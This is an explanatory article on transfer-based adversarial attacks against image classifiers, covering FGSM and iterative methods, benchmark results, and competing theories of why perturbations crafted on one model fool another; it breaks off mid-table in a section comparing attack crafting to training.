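# Transfer-based adversarial attacks: how examples crafted on a substitute model fool another model, and why they often fail

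## What a transfer-based attack is and how its success is measured

A transfer-based adversarial attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker alters an input until a substitute model, which they can inspect, gets it wrong, and then submits the altered input to the target model. Sometimes the input fools the target too, a property researchers call transferability. They have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

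An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person still sees the original content, but the model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation, or noise, and the largest perturbation allowed is the budget, ε. Most image studies apply the budget to each colour value separately (an ℓ∞ constraint). Image files store colours on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value move by up to 16 steps. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the model must give one particular wrong answer.

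Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that examples crafted on one neural network also fooled others, including networks trained on different data. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues used this finding in a practical attack, crafting examples on a substitute model they had trained on the target's outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of examples that transfer at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100 per cent, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

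### Access to the target

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's architecture, parameters and gradients, and can directly compute which change to the input most increases the target's error. A black-box attacker has none of these. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets back from the target. Score-based attacks use the class scores the target returns, while decision-based attacks use only the returned label. Both query the target repeatedly and adjust the input according to its outputs. A transfer-based attack needs no output from the target while crafting the example, because all the computation happens on the substitute model.

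According to Kurakin and colleagues, searching by queries generally takes far longer per example than crafting on a substitute, but it doesn't require training a substitute first. An attacker who relies on queries also faces rate limits, and the operator may notice thousands of near-identical images. A transfer attack avoids these problems, but the attacker can't tell whether an example works until the target has received it. Some methods combine the two approaches, starting from a transferred example and refining it with queries. In *TransferBench*, Brau and colleagues (2025) tested such hybrids in 17 settings and found that the queries added little or nothing.

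The attacker first obtains a substitute, either by downloading a pretrained classifier or by training one on the target's data or similar data. They then craft a perturbation that stays within the budget and makes the substitute misclassify the image. Finally, they save the altered image and submit it to the target. Nearly all the research concerns the crafting step, and nearly all crafting methods derive from one formula.

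### Crafting the perturbation

Let *f′* be the substitute, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. The loss *L*(*f′*(*x*), *y*) is a number that grows as the substitute's prediction gets worse. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker adjusts the image's pixels to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient ∇ₓ*L*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value in the image increases.

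The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f'(x), y)\right)$$

The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 where a higher colour value would raise the loss and −1 where a lower one would. Every colour value therefore moves by the full budget, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation within the budget could raise it more. The total rise would be ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 of these entries, so tiny individual changes add up to a large one.

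The loss is not linear, though, and over a step of 16/255 the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide. The iterative version, I-FGSM (also called the basic iterative method), takes *T* smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f'(x_t^{adv}), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0^{adv} = x$$

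Here *t* is the step number, and Π clips each value to within ε of the original. A common choice is α = ε/*T*, which lets a colour value change by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for that label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget. Kurakin and colleagues consider the name confusing because I-FGSM also follows gradients and projects the result back. Usage also varies. For example, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, count repeated random restarts as part of PGD and treat the random start in their training procedure as optional.

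### The models and the test bed

The two main families of classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs, and successive layers combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. A ViT cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image has 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and relates the patches by attention, which computes how much each patch should use information from every other. A ViT can connect opposite corners of an image in its first layer, whereas a CNN needs many layers to do so. Both are differentiable, so FGSM and its successors can run on either.

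Results from different papers are hard to compare because authors choose their own models, budgets and baselines. Wang and colleagues published a benchmark in February 2026 to address this, after finding that several newer attacks did no better than older ones under identical conditions. They reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them on a common set-up. Many of the measurements in the following sections come from those tests.

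The images are a set of 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs, which the benchmark shrinks from 299 × 299 to 224 × 224 pixels. ImageNet is the standard collection for training and testing image classifiers. The budget is 16/255 and the step size 1.6/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Unless an attack requires something else, the substitute is ResNet-50. Thirteen models then classify the results:

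| Model | Kind | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN, the usual substitute | Shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block |
| VGG-16 | CNN | A plain stack of small filters |
| MobileNet-v2 | CNN | Lightweight layers for mobile devices |
| Inception-v3 | CNN | Filters of several sizes side by side |
| ViT | Transformer | Attention among all patches |
| PiT | Transformer | Fewer, coarser patches in deeper layers |
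| Visformer | Transformer | A mixture of convolution and attention |
| Swin | Transformer | Attention within small windows that shift between layers |
| AT | Defence | Adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples |
| HGD | Defence | A denoising network in front of the classifier |
| RS | Defence | Randomised smoothing: a vote over many noisy copies of the image |
| NRP | Defence | A network that strips perturbations from the image |
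| DiffPure | Defence | A diffusion model that adds noise and then removes it |

Measured success rates can depend on how the images are stored and which model weights are used. Some studies test adversarial images as floating-point arrays, which hold finer gradations than an image file can, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each example as a PNG or JPG first. They also recommend the current ResNet weights from torchvision, a widely used software library. Models with these weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool than those with the older weights, so two papers that both name ResNet-50 may have used models that differ in robustness.

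### What the success rate includes

The benchmark's measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which corresponds to the transfer rate whenever the target differs from the substitute:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right)$$

*A* is the set of altered images, *f* is the target model, and *yᵢ* is the correct label of image *i*. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the target's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the target gets 365 of 1,000 altered images wrong, the rate is 36.5 per cent.

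As written, the formula has no term for the target's answer on the original image. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial attack as changing a correct answer into a wrong one, but an image that the target already misclassified before the attack would also add to this sum.

The difference is probably small for most targets. The images match the development set of a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. Its organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, gathered new photographs, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand, so the set favours pictures that an ordinary classifier already gets right. In *CAAD 2018* (2018), the "success rate" on 1,000 development images with no attack is between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent for five of the seven targets, and 10.7 and 22.2 per cent for the other two. The highest figure belongs to a defence that trades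 accuracy on clean images for resistance to attacks.

Against the adversarially trained target, FGSM is counted as succeeding on 40.0 per cent of the images and I-FGSM on 39.7 per cent. I-FGSM's rate against the undefended VGG-16 is lower, at 36.5 per cent, so taken literally, these figures would mean that adversarial training is worse than no defence.

Errors on clean images are the most likely explanation. The benchmark cites Wong and colleagues for its AT model, and this kind of adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations of 4/255 correctly classifies 60.2 per cent of unaltered ImageNet validation images, which is an error rate of 39.8 per cent. That is close to the benchmark's figure, but the match is limited evidence because the benchmark uses a different network and its 1,000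 competition images are probably easier than the validation set.

The benchmark's tables provide better evidence. Going from FGSM to I-FGSM cuts the success rate on Inception-v3 from 32.8 to 17.7 per cent but changes the AT figure by only 0.3 points. The lowest AT figure under any untargeted attack is 38.4 per cent, for ADA, which scores only 1.4 per cent against the HGD denoiser. Because the AT figure barely changes with the strength of the attack, it looks like a floor set by errors the model makes without any attack. Randomised smoothing shows a similar pattern at a lower level, with 26.8 per cent under FGSM and 26.2 under I-FGSM. All but one of the targeted attacks score 0.3 per cent or less against AT, as one would expect if most of its errors were of this kind, because they would rarely match the label the attacker chose.

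Noise of 16/255 may harm the AT model whatever its direction, but this probably explains only a few points. The two rates are almost identical, even though FGSM moves nearly every colour value by the full budget and I-FGSM usually moves many of them less.

So most of the 40 per cent is probably error that the model makes anyway. The exact amount is unknown because the benchmark has no row for unaltered images. If the target gets a share *c* of the clean images wrong and still gets them wrong after the attack, the success rate among the images it originally classified correctly is (ASR − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For I-FGSM's 39.7 per cent, this corrected rate would be about 3 per cent if the clean error were 38 per cent, and about 23 per cent if it were 22 per cent. The correction doesn't change how attacks rank against the same target, but it does change comparisons between an adversarially trained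 target and an ordinary one.

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) measures transfer on 200 images that both the source and the target classify correctly, so errors the target already makes do not count as successful attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) publishes its models' clean accuracy, which shows readers how often each model errs without an attack. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a "fooling rate" *Q*/*P*, where *P* is the number of examples that fool the substitute and *Q* is the number of those that also fool the target. This separates failure to transfer from failure to fool the substitute, which matters for FGSM because it fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2 per cent of the images in the benchmark. The rate can still include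 clean errors, because an image that both models misclassified before the attack can count towards both *P* and *Q*.

The benchmark's averages can also mislead, because they cover all thirteen models, including the substitute, ResNet-50. The attack on ResNet-50 is white-box, and I-FGSM scores 99.6 per cent on it. Across all thirteen models, FGSM averages 30.3 per cent and I-FGSM 27.7 per cent, a gap of under three points. Across the other twelve, the averages are 28.7 and 21.7 per cent, a gap of seven points.

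## Why an example made on one model can fool another

A linear classifier with four inputs shows why an attack can transfer to another model and why it is weaker there. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks the first of two classes if the total is positive. Suppose the substitute has the weights (3, −1, 2, 0.5) and the target has (2, 1, 1, −1). For one example from the first class, the total is 0.3 in both models. The attacker has to push this total, called the margin, below zero.

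To lower the substitute's margin, FGSM reduces the inputs with a positive weight by ε and raises the one with a negative weight by ε:

| Input | Substitute weight | Target weight | Change to the input | Effect on substitute's margin | Effect on target's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −ε | −3ε | −2ε |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | +ε | −ε | +ε |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −ε | −2ε | −ε |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −ε | −0.5ε | +ε |
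| Total | | | | −6.5ε | −ε |

The substitute's margin becomes 0.3 − 6.5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.3/6.5 ≈ 0.046. The target's margin becomes 0.3 − ε, so the same attack flips the target's answer only at ε = 0.3. An attacker with access to the target would instead lower the first three inputs and raise the fourth. That reduces the margin by (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)ε = 5ε, so the answer flips at ε = 0.06.

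The target is therefore almost as fragile as the substitute, with a threshold of 0.06 compared with 0.046. The transferred attack needs five times the budget of a direct attack on the target because it moves inputs 2 and 4 in the wrong direction, which cancels two-thirds of the progress from inputs 1 and 3.

### Gradient alignment

The gradient of a linear model's total with respect to its inputs is simply the list of weights. Gradient alignment measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 6.5/(3.77 × 2.65) ≈ 0.65, where 6.5 is the sum of the products of matching weights, and 3.77 and 2.65 are the lengths of the two weight vectors. (The 6.5 in the table is the sum of the substitute's absolute weights, and the two agree by coincidence.)

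For images, even a much lower cosine would indicate substantial agreement, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 colour values typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. The comparison makes sense because both models take the same pixels as input, whereas perturbations of internal representations have no such common coordinates.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the role of the cosine for models in general. They define the transferability of an example as the target's loss on it, and approximate that loss by a straight line around the original input. If ∇ℓ̂ is the substitute's gradient and ∇ℓ the target's, and the budget limits the straight-line length of the perturbation (an ℓ₂ constraint), the best attack on the substitute follows ∇ℓ̂. The target's loss then rises by

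$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2} = \varepsilon \cdot S \cdot R, \qquad S = \|\nabla\ell\|_2, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2}$$

*S* is the size of the target's own gradient and measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack. *R* is the cosine, which equals 1 for a white-box attack, so it gives the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after the transfer.

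With an ℓ₂ budget, the attack in the worked example would keep 65 per cent of its effect. The sign attack keeps only 20 per cent, because it uses the same step size for the substitute's weak weights as for its strong ones, and here the two models disagree on the weak ones. For the per-value budgets common in image studies, the surviving fraction is the sum of the target's gradient entries, each multiplied by the sign of the substitute's entry, divided by the sum of the target's absolute entries. The cosine is a useful guide to this fraction but doesn't give it directly.

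A third factor in the analysis is the substitute's complexity. A flexible, weakly regularised model can have a bumpy loss surface whose peaks move when the attacker retrains it on a fresh sample of the same data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on the target because the target's loss surface may have no peak there. Demontis and colleagues measure this variability as *V*, the variance of the loss at a given input across substitutes trained on different samples.

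They tested the three factors on handwritten 8s and 9s from the MNIST collection. The target and the substitute each had 5,900 training images, with no overlap. They trained a more complex and a simpler version of each of six learning methods, which ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks and random forests. For the methods that have gradients, the more complex version had larger input gradients and was easier to attack directly. However, examples made on the simpler versions transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the training data.

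The results for alignment also matched the formula. Pairs of models with a higher cosine produced more similar perturbations, and the errors caused by the transferred attack were closer to those caused by the white-box attack. The main findings held in a second test on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program.

The formula doesn't cover random forests, which have no gradients, yet examples crafted on other models easily fooled them on the digits. In one decision tree, the answer depended on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attacks changed only a few features and so rarely affected every tree.

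These were two-class problems, and the neural networks had just two hidden layers. *S* and *V* can be compared only between models trained by the same method, and an attacker can't compute *R* without the target's gradient. The straight-line approximation is least accurate for a deep network at a large perturbation budget.

### How much two models share

A single cosine compares only the best direction for each model, although many other directions may also work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted the perturbations that each raise the loss enough to fool the model and are perpendicular to one another, so that none is a mixture of the others. If each must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, their number is at most 1/α², rounded down, or the number of input dimensions, whichever is smaller. For example, if an attack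 needs only 15 per cent of the largest possible rise in loss, α is 0.15 and there can be up to 44 such directions.

"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports that, for two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image fooled the source model, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the source in 99 per cent of cases and the target in 89 per cent. For two CNNs, the overlap was much smaller, with an average of 15.18 directions on the source and only 2.24 that transferred, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63 per cent of the time. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore applies only to the fully connected pair.

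Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes from one class to another. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than an image was to either of them. This held in adversarial directions, random directions and the direction of a real image from another class.

For a pair of neural networks, the substitute's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the gap from there to the target's boundary was 0.32. A perturbation of about 2 would cross both, well within the budget of 5. The worked example is a much worse pair, since the substitute's boundary is at 0.046 and the target's is another 0.254 beyond it. The gaps were also much larger for attacks crafted on a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, which the researchers attributed to how their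 implementation handled multiple classes.

These results might suggest that any two accurate but fragile models will share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for a perturbation that can be computed without a model. To attack a classifier of 3s and 7s, they shifted each 3 in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and each 7 in the opposite direction. The proof assumes that the classifier's final layer separates the classes roughly along the line between their averages, and that the shift keeps roughly the same direction after the earlier layers have transformed the image. Under these conditions, it guarantees only that the shift fools the model with non-zero probability.

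The measured effect was larger. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear model, from 99.3 to 51 per cent for a quadratic model and from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network. For a CNN, which did not meet the second condition, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 76 per cent.

The hypothesis is false in general, though, and the same paper gives a counterexample. On unaltered images of 3s and 7s, more than 60 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that their values had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and tell the class from the sign of the product, but a linear model can't use this cue. Both models were still accurate and still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but neither model's examples fooled the other.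 An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

Accurate models can differ in this way on real data as well as on images with artificially altered pixels. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies large collections of models that perform almost equally well on the same task but use different features or decision boundaries. For small decision trees trained on criminal-recidivism data, accuracy under attack rose as the collection became more diverse, because the operator could switch to a model that the attack did not fool.

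### A theory based on the shape of the data

*A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) gives conditions under which transfer is certain. Chen and Liu assume that natural inputs lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Photographs, for example, are a small part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. They also assume that the classes are at least 2λ apart on this surface, that the budget δ is no larger than λ, and that the target classifies every natural input correctly.

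The last assumption concerns the models. Each is a product of two functions, *f*(*x*) = *f*_b(*x*)·φ(*x*), and the sign of the product gives the class. With two classes, *A* and *B*, and *d* for distance, the functions are

$$f_b(x) = \frac{d(x,B) - d(x,A)}{d(x,B) + d(x,A)}, \qquad \varphi(x) = \frac{r - d(x,M)}{r + d(x,M)}$$

The first function is positive when *x* is closer to class *A* and negative when it is closer to *B*. The target uses the true classes, while the substitute uses the regions it has learned. The second function equals 1 when *x* is on the manifold *M*, falls to zero at a distance of *r* from it, and is negative beyond that. An input pushed further than *r* from the manifold therefore gets the wrong label even if it is still much closer to the right class.

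Chen and Liu's main positive result is that if the two models have the same φ, every adversarial example of the substitute transfers, provided the original input lies in one of the regions the substitute has learned. The budget is too small to move the input from one class to the other, so neither model's *f*_b changes sign. The substitute's answer can therefore change only if φ changes sign, and since the target has the same φ, its answer changes too. This holds even if the substitute mislabeled the original input, which would explain why Papernot and colleagues could attack a target with a substitute that copied it poorly.

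In a second result, φ follows the regions that each model has learned, which blocks perturbations pointing straight off the manifold from those regions. The substitute's adversarial examples then cannot transfer if the original input lies in a region the substitute has learned and all points of the manifold within the perturbation budget belong to one of the true classes. Chen and Liu conclude that examples off the manifold contribute more to transfer attacks than examples on it.

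A theorem also addresses why success rates are hard to raise. Every natural input has an adversarial example off the manifold if *r* is smaller than a constant that depends on how sharply the manifold bends. Where the manifold folds tightly, moving away from one part can bring the input close to another, so some inputs may have no such example within the budget. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and nobody knows the constant for real images.

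The positive result weakens when ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, approximate these idealised functions. Chen and Liu can then prove only that the target's confidence in its original answer must be low, which doesn't guarantee a wrong label. The negative result still holds with adjusted parameters. More fundamentally, the theorem assumes that the two models share φ, so it doesn't explain why separately trained models would learn the same geometry.

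### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the similarity to the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

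$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any γ. It helps to classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or an ear if they predict the label equally well. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will then fool all of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that these features are small patterns entangled with the larger ones that people recognise.

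To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels look wrong to a person. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and perturbed each training image until an ordinary classifier gave it a different, chosen label. They then used that label for training. For example, a picture of a dog, changed imperceptibly so that the classifier labelled it "cat", became a training example for "cat". They tested the new networks on unaltered images with their correct labels.

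When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test images correctly. Normal training gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. On a subset of ImageNet, the new network scored 87.9 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for normal training. These results suggest that the perturbations had exploited more than quirks of the first classifier, because such quirks alone should have taught the new network nothing useful.

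When the wrong labels are random, a network may also learn from robust features, because the perturbations can strengthen them slightly. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by giving every class a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, become "horse". A network that learned from the visible content of these images would consistently learn the wrong answer and do worse than chance on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on the ImageNet subset.

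Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on the version with fixed wrong labels, using perturbations made on a ResNet-50. When trained normally, the architectures that had learned more from these images were fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is what one would expect if shared features cause transfer, although five architectures are a small sample.

### Examples that exploit only one model

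Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a model without touching any features it shares with others. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the model to attack, and ten more from different random starting points. He then searched for a perturbation that minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{wrong}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked model *f* towards a chosen wrong label, and the second keeps the ten other models on the correct one. To measure transfer, Nakkiran used a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search, and counted how often it gave the same chosen label:

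| Budget | Attack | Fools the attacked model | Transfers to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per colour value | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| 8/255 per colour value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| ℓ₂ length of 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| ℓ₂ length of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% |

He then repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels at the 8/255 budget. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but one trained on the non-transferring examples classified only 2.5 per cent correctly. The second network had learned from the visible content instead, and gave ordinary images the shifted wrong label 75.9 per cent of the time.

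Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features, by any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting alone can therefore produce adversarial examples.

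The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs, only to show that fixing them would not remove adversarial examples. They also took the result as support for their account of transfer, because the examples that failed to transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing useful. It remained unclear how often an ordinary attack produces each kind.

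### Measuring the mixture

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, devised a score for individual examples. They retrained the attacked model four times with the same architecture and procedure but different random seeds, and averaged the class probabilities of the four copies. If a perturbation has changed a feature that training reliably picks up, this average should change. If it has exploited a blind spot in one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug, the average should stay almost the same. The score is

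$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde{f}(x_{\text{src}}) \,\|\, \tilde{f}(x_{\text{adv}})\right)}{\rho_{y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

*f̃* is the average of the copies, *x*_src is the original image, and *x*_adv is the adversarial one. *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average distance between *f̃*'s outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A score of 0 means the perturbation doesn't change the copies' average output, and a score of 1 means it changes that output as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would.

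The score measures transfer between copies, so Crawford and colleagues looked for independent evidence that it is related to features. They compared ordinary PGD examples with examples made by Nakkiran's method, which score close to zero by design. First they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. A network trained this way should respond to real features much as it did before the changes. Of the PGD examples, 95.1 per cent kept their adversarial label. Of the examples made by Nakkiran's method, 3.9 per cent kept theirs and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label.

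The second test was retraining on images with wrong labels. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 62.0 per cent accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images when the training labels were random, and 33.4 per cent when they were fixed wrong labels. Networks trained on non-transferring examples reached 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about the level of guessing.

The team then scored the examples that PGD produced at different budgets on CIFAR-10, counting only those that changed the attacked model's answer. The table gives the share that scored below 0.10, for three ways of training a ResNet-50:

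| Budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Under standard training, most successful examples at the smallest budget, 1/255, are bugs, and at 8/255 almost none are. Bugs exploit a blind spot, which often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a feature, but once the budget allows both, gradient attacks mostly change features. The number of bugs still rises between 1/255 and 3/255 before it falls, because many more attacks succeed at 3/255. The model classifies 66.5 per cent of the images correctly at 1/255 and only 3.7 per cent at 3/255.

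On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the share scoring below 0.10 also fell, but at larger budgets. It was 34.7 per cent at 3/255, 10.3 per cent at 8/255 and 1.2 per cent at 16/255. The budget at which features become dominant therefore depends on the data and the model.

The other two training methods help separate the two weaknesses. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. It made bugs rarer, but the smallest perturbation that changed the shared features stayed at about 3/255 on average, the same as under standard training. Adversarial training raised that figure to about 13/255. At 8/255, many of the examples that succeed against the adversarially trained model are still bugs, because that budget is usually too small to reverse its features. Crawford and colleagues also found that bugs sit at sharp points of the loss surface, which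 connects them with the work on flat maxima.

Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only the features that a robust model uses, and ordinary training on it gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues replicated this, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 2.0 per cent, against 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. But only 9.6 per cent of the successful examples at that budget scored below 0.10, so bugs explain little of the gap. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had relearned fragile features from the supposedly robust images.

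Both validation tests compare ordinary examples with ones deliberately built not to transfer, so they support the score at the two ends of its scale better than they support the cut-off of 0.10. The researchers expect a continuum between bugs and features, and they caution that the score may not work for architectures whose results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

An example can also score above 0.10 without transferring, because the copies' probabilities can move without changing their answer. In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD examples at 8/255 produced the chosen label on a retrained copy only about half the time, although this measure classes hardly any examples at that budget as bugs.

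Transfer to other architectures is even harder. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM succeeds far less often on the other twelve models than on ResNet-50. If the CIFAR-10 results carry over to ImageNet, bugs can explain little of that drop at a budget of 16/255. More likely, the perturbations mostly change features that retrained copies of ResNet-50 would share but other architectures use differently or not at all.

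## How a perturbation overfits the substitute

An attack that fools the substitute more often can fool other models less often. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM takes a single step and fools the substitute, ResNet-50, on 49.2 per cent of the images. I-FGSM takes ten smaller steps within the same budget and fools it on 99.6 per cent, but does worse on all seven of the other undefended models:

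| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the substitute) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported this pattern a decade earlier in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They crafted examples on an Inception-v3 network at a budget of 16/255 and tested those that fooled it on a second copy trained from a different random start. The copy was fooled by 56 per cent of the FGSM examples and 46 per cent of the I-FGSM examples. A third method, which took many steps towards the label the network ranked least likely, fooled the first network more than 99 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent of its examples transferred. The researchers suggested that iterative methods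 might overfit to the parameters of one network, but did not investigate further.

These percentages leave out examples that failed on the first network. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every image, the copy misclassified 52 per cent under FGSM and 51 per cent under I-FGSM. I-FGSM had fooled the first network more often, which made up for its lower transfer rate. FGSM still led clearly, by 28 per cent to 17, on a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if the correct label drops out of the model's five best guesses.

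Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) developed this suggestion into an explanation in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. FGSM "underfits" the substitute because it relies on the gradient at the original image, which is a poor guide over a large step. I-FGSM follows the substitute's loss closely and can end at a peak that other models lack. For examples crafted on Inception-v3, switching from FGSM to I-FGSM raised the success rate against Inception-v3 itself from 72.3 to 100 per cent, but lowered it against ResNet-152 from 25.3 to 16.2 per cent. All the models had classified the original images correctly, so these figures don't include images the models already got wrong. I-FGSM did not always reduce transfer. Examples crafted on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often with I-FGSM (35.8 per cent) than with FGSM (32.7 per cent).

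### The analogy with training

Dong and colleagues compare crafting an adversarial example to training a model:

| | Training a classifier | Crafting an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
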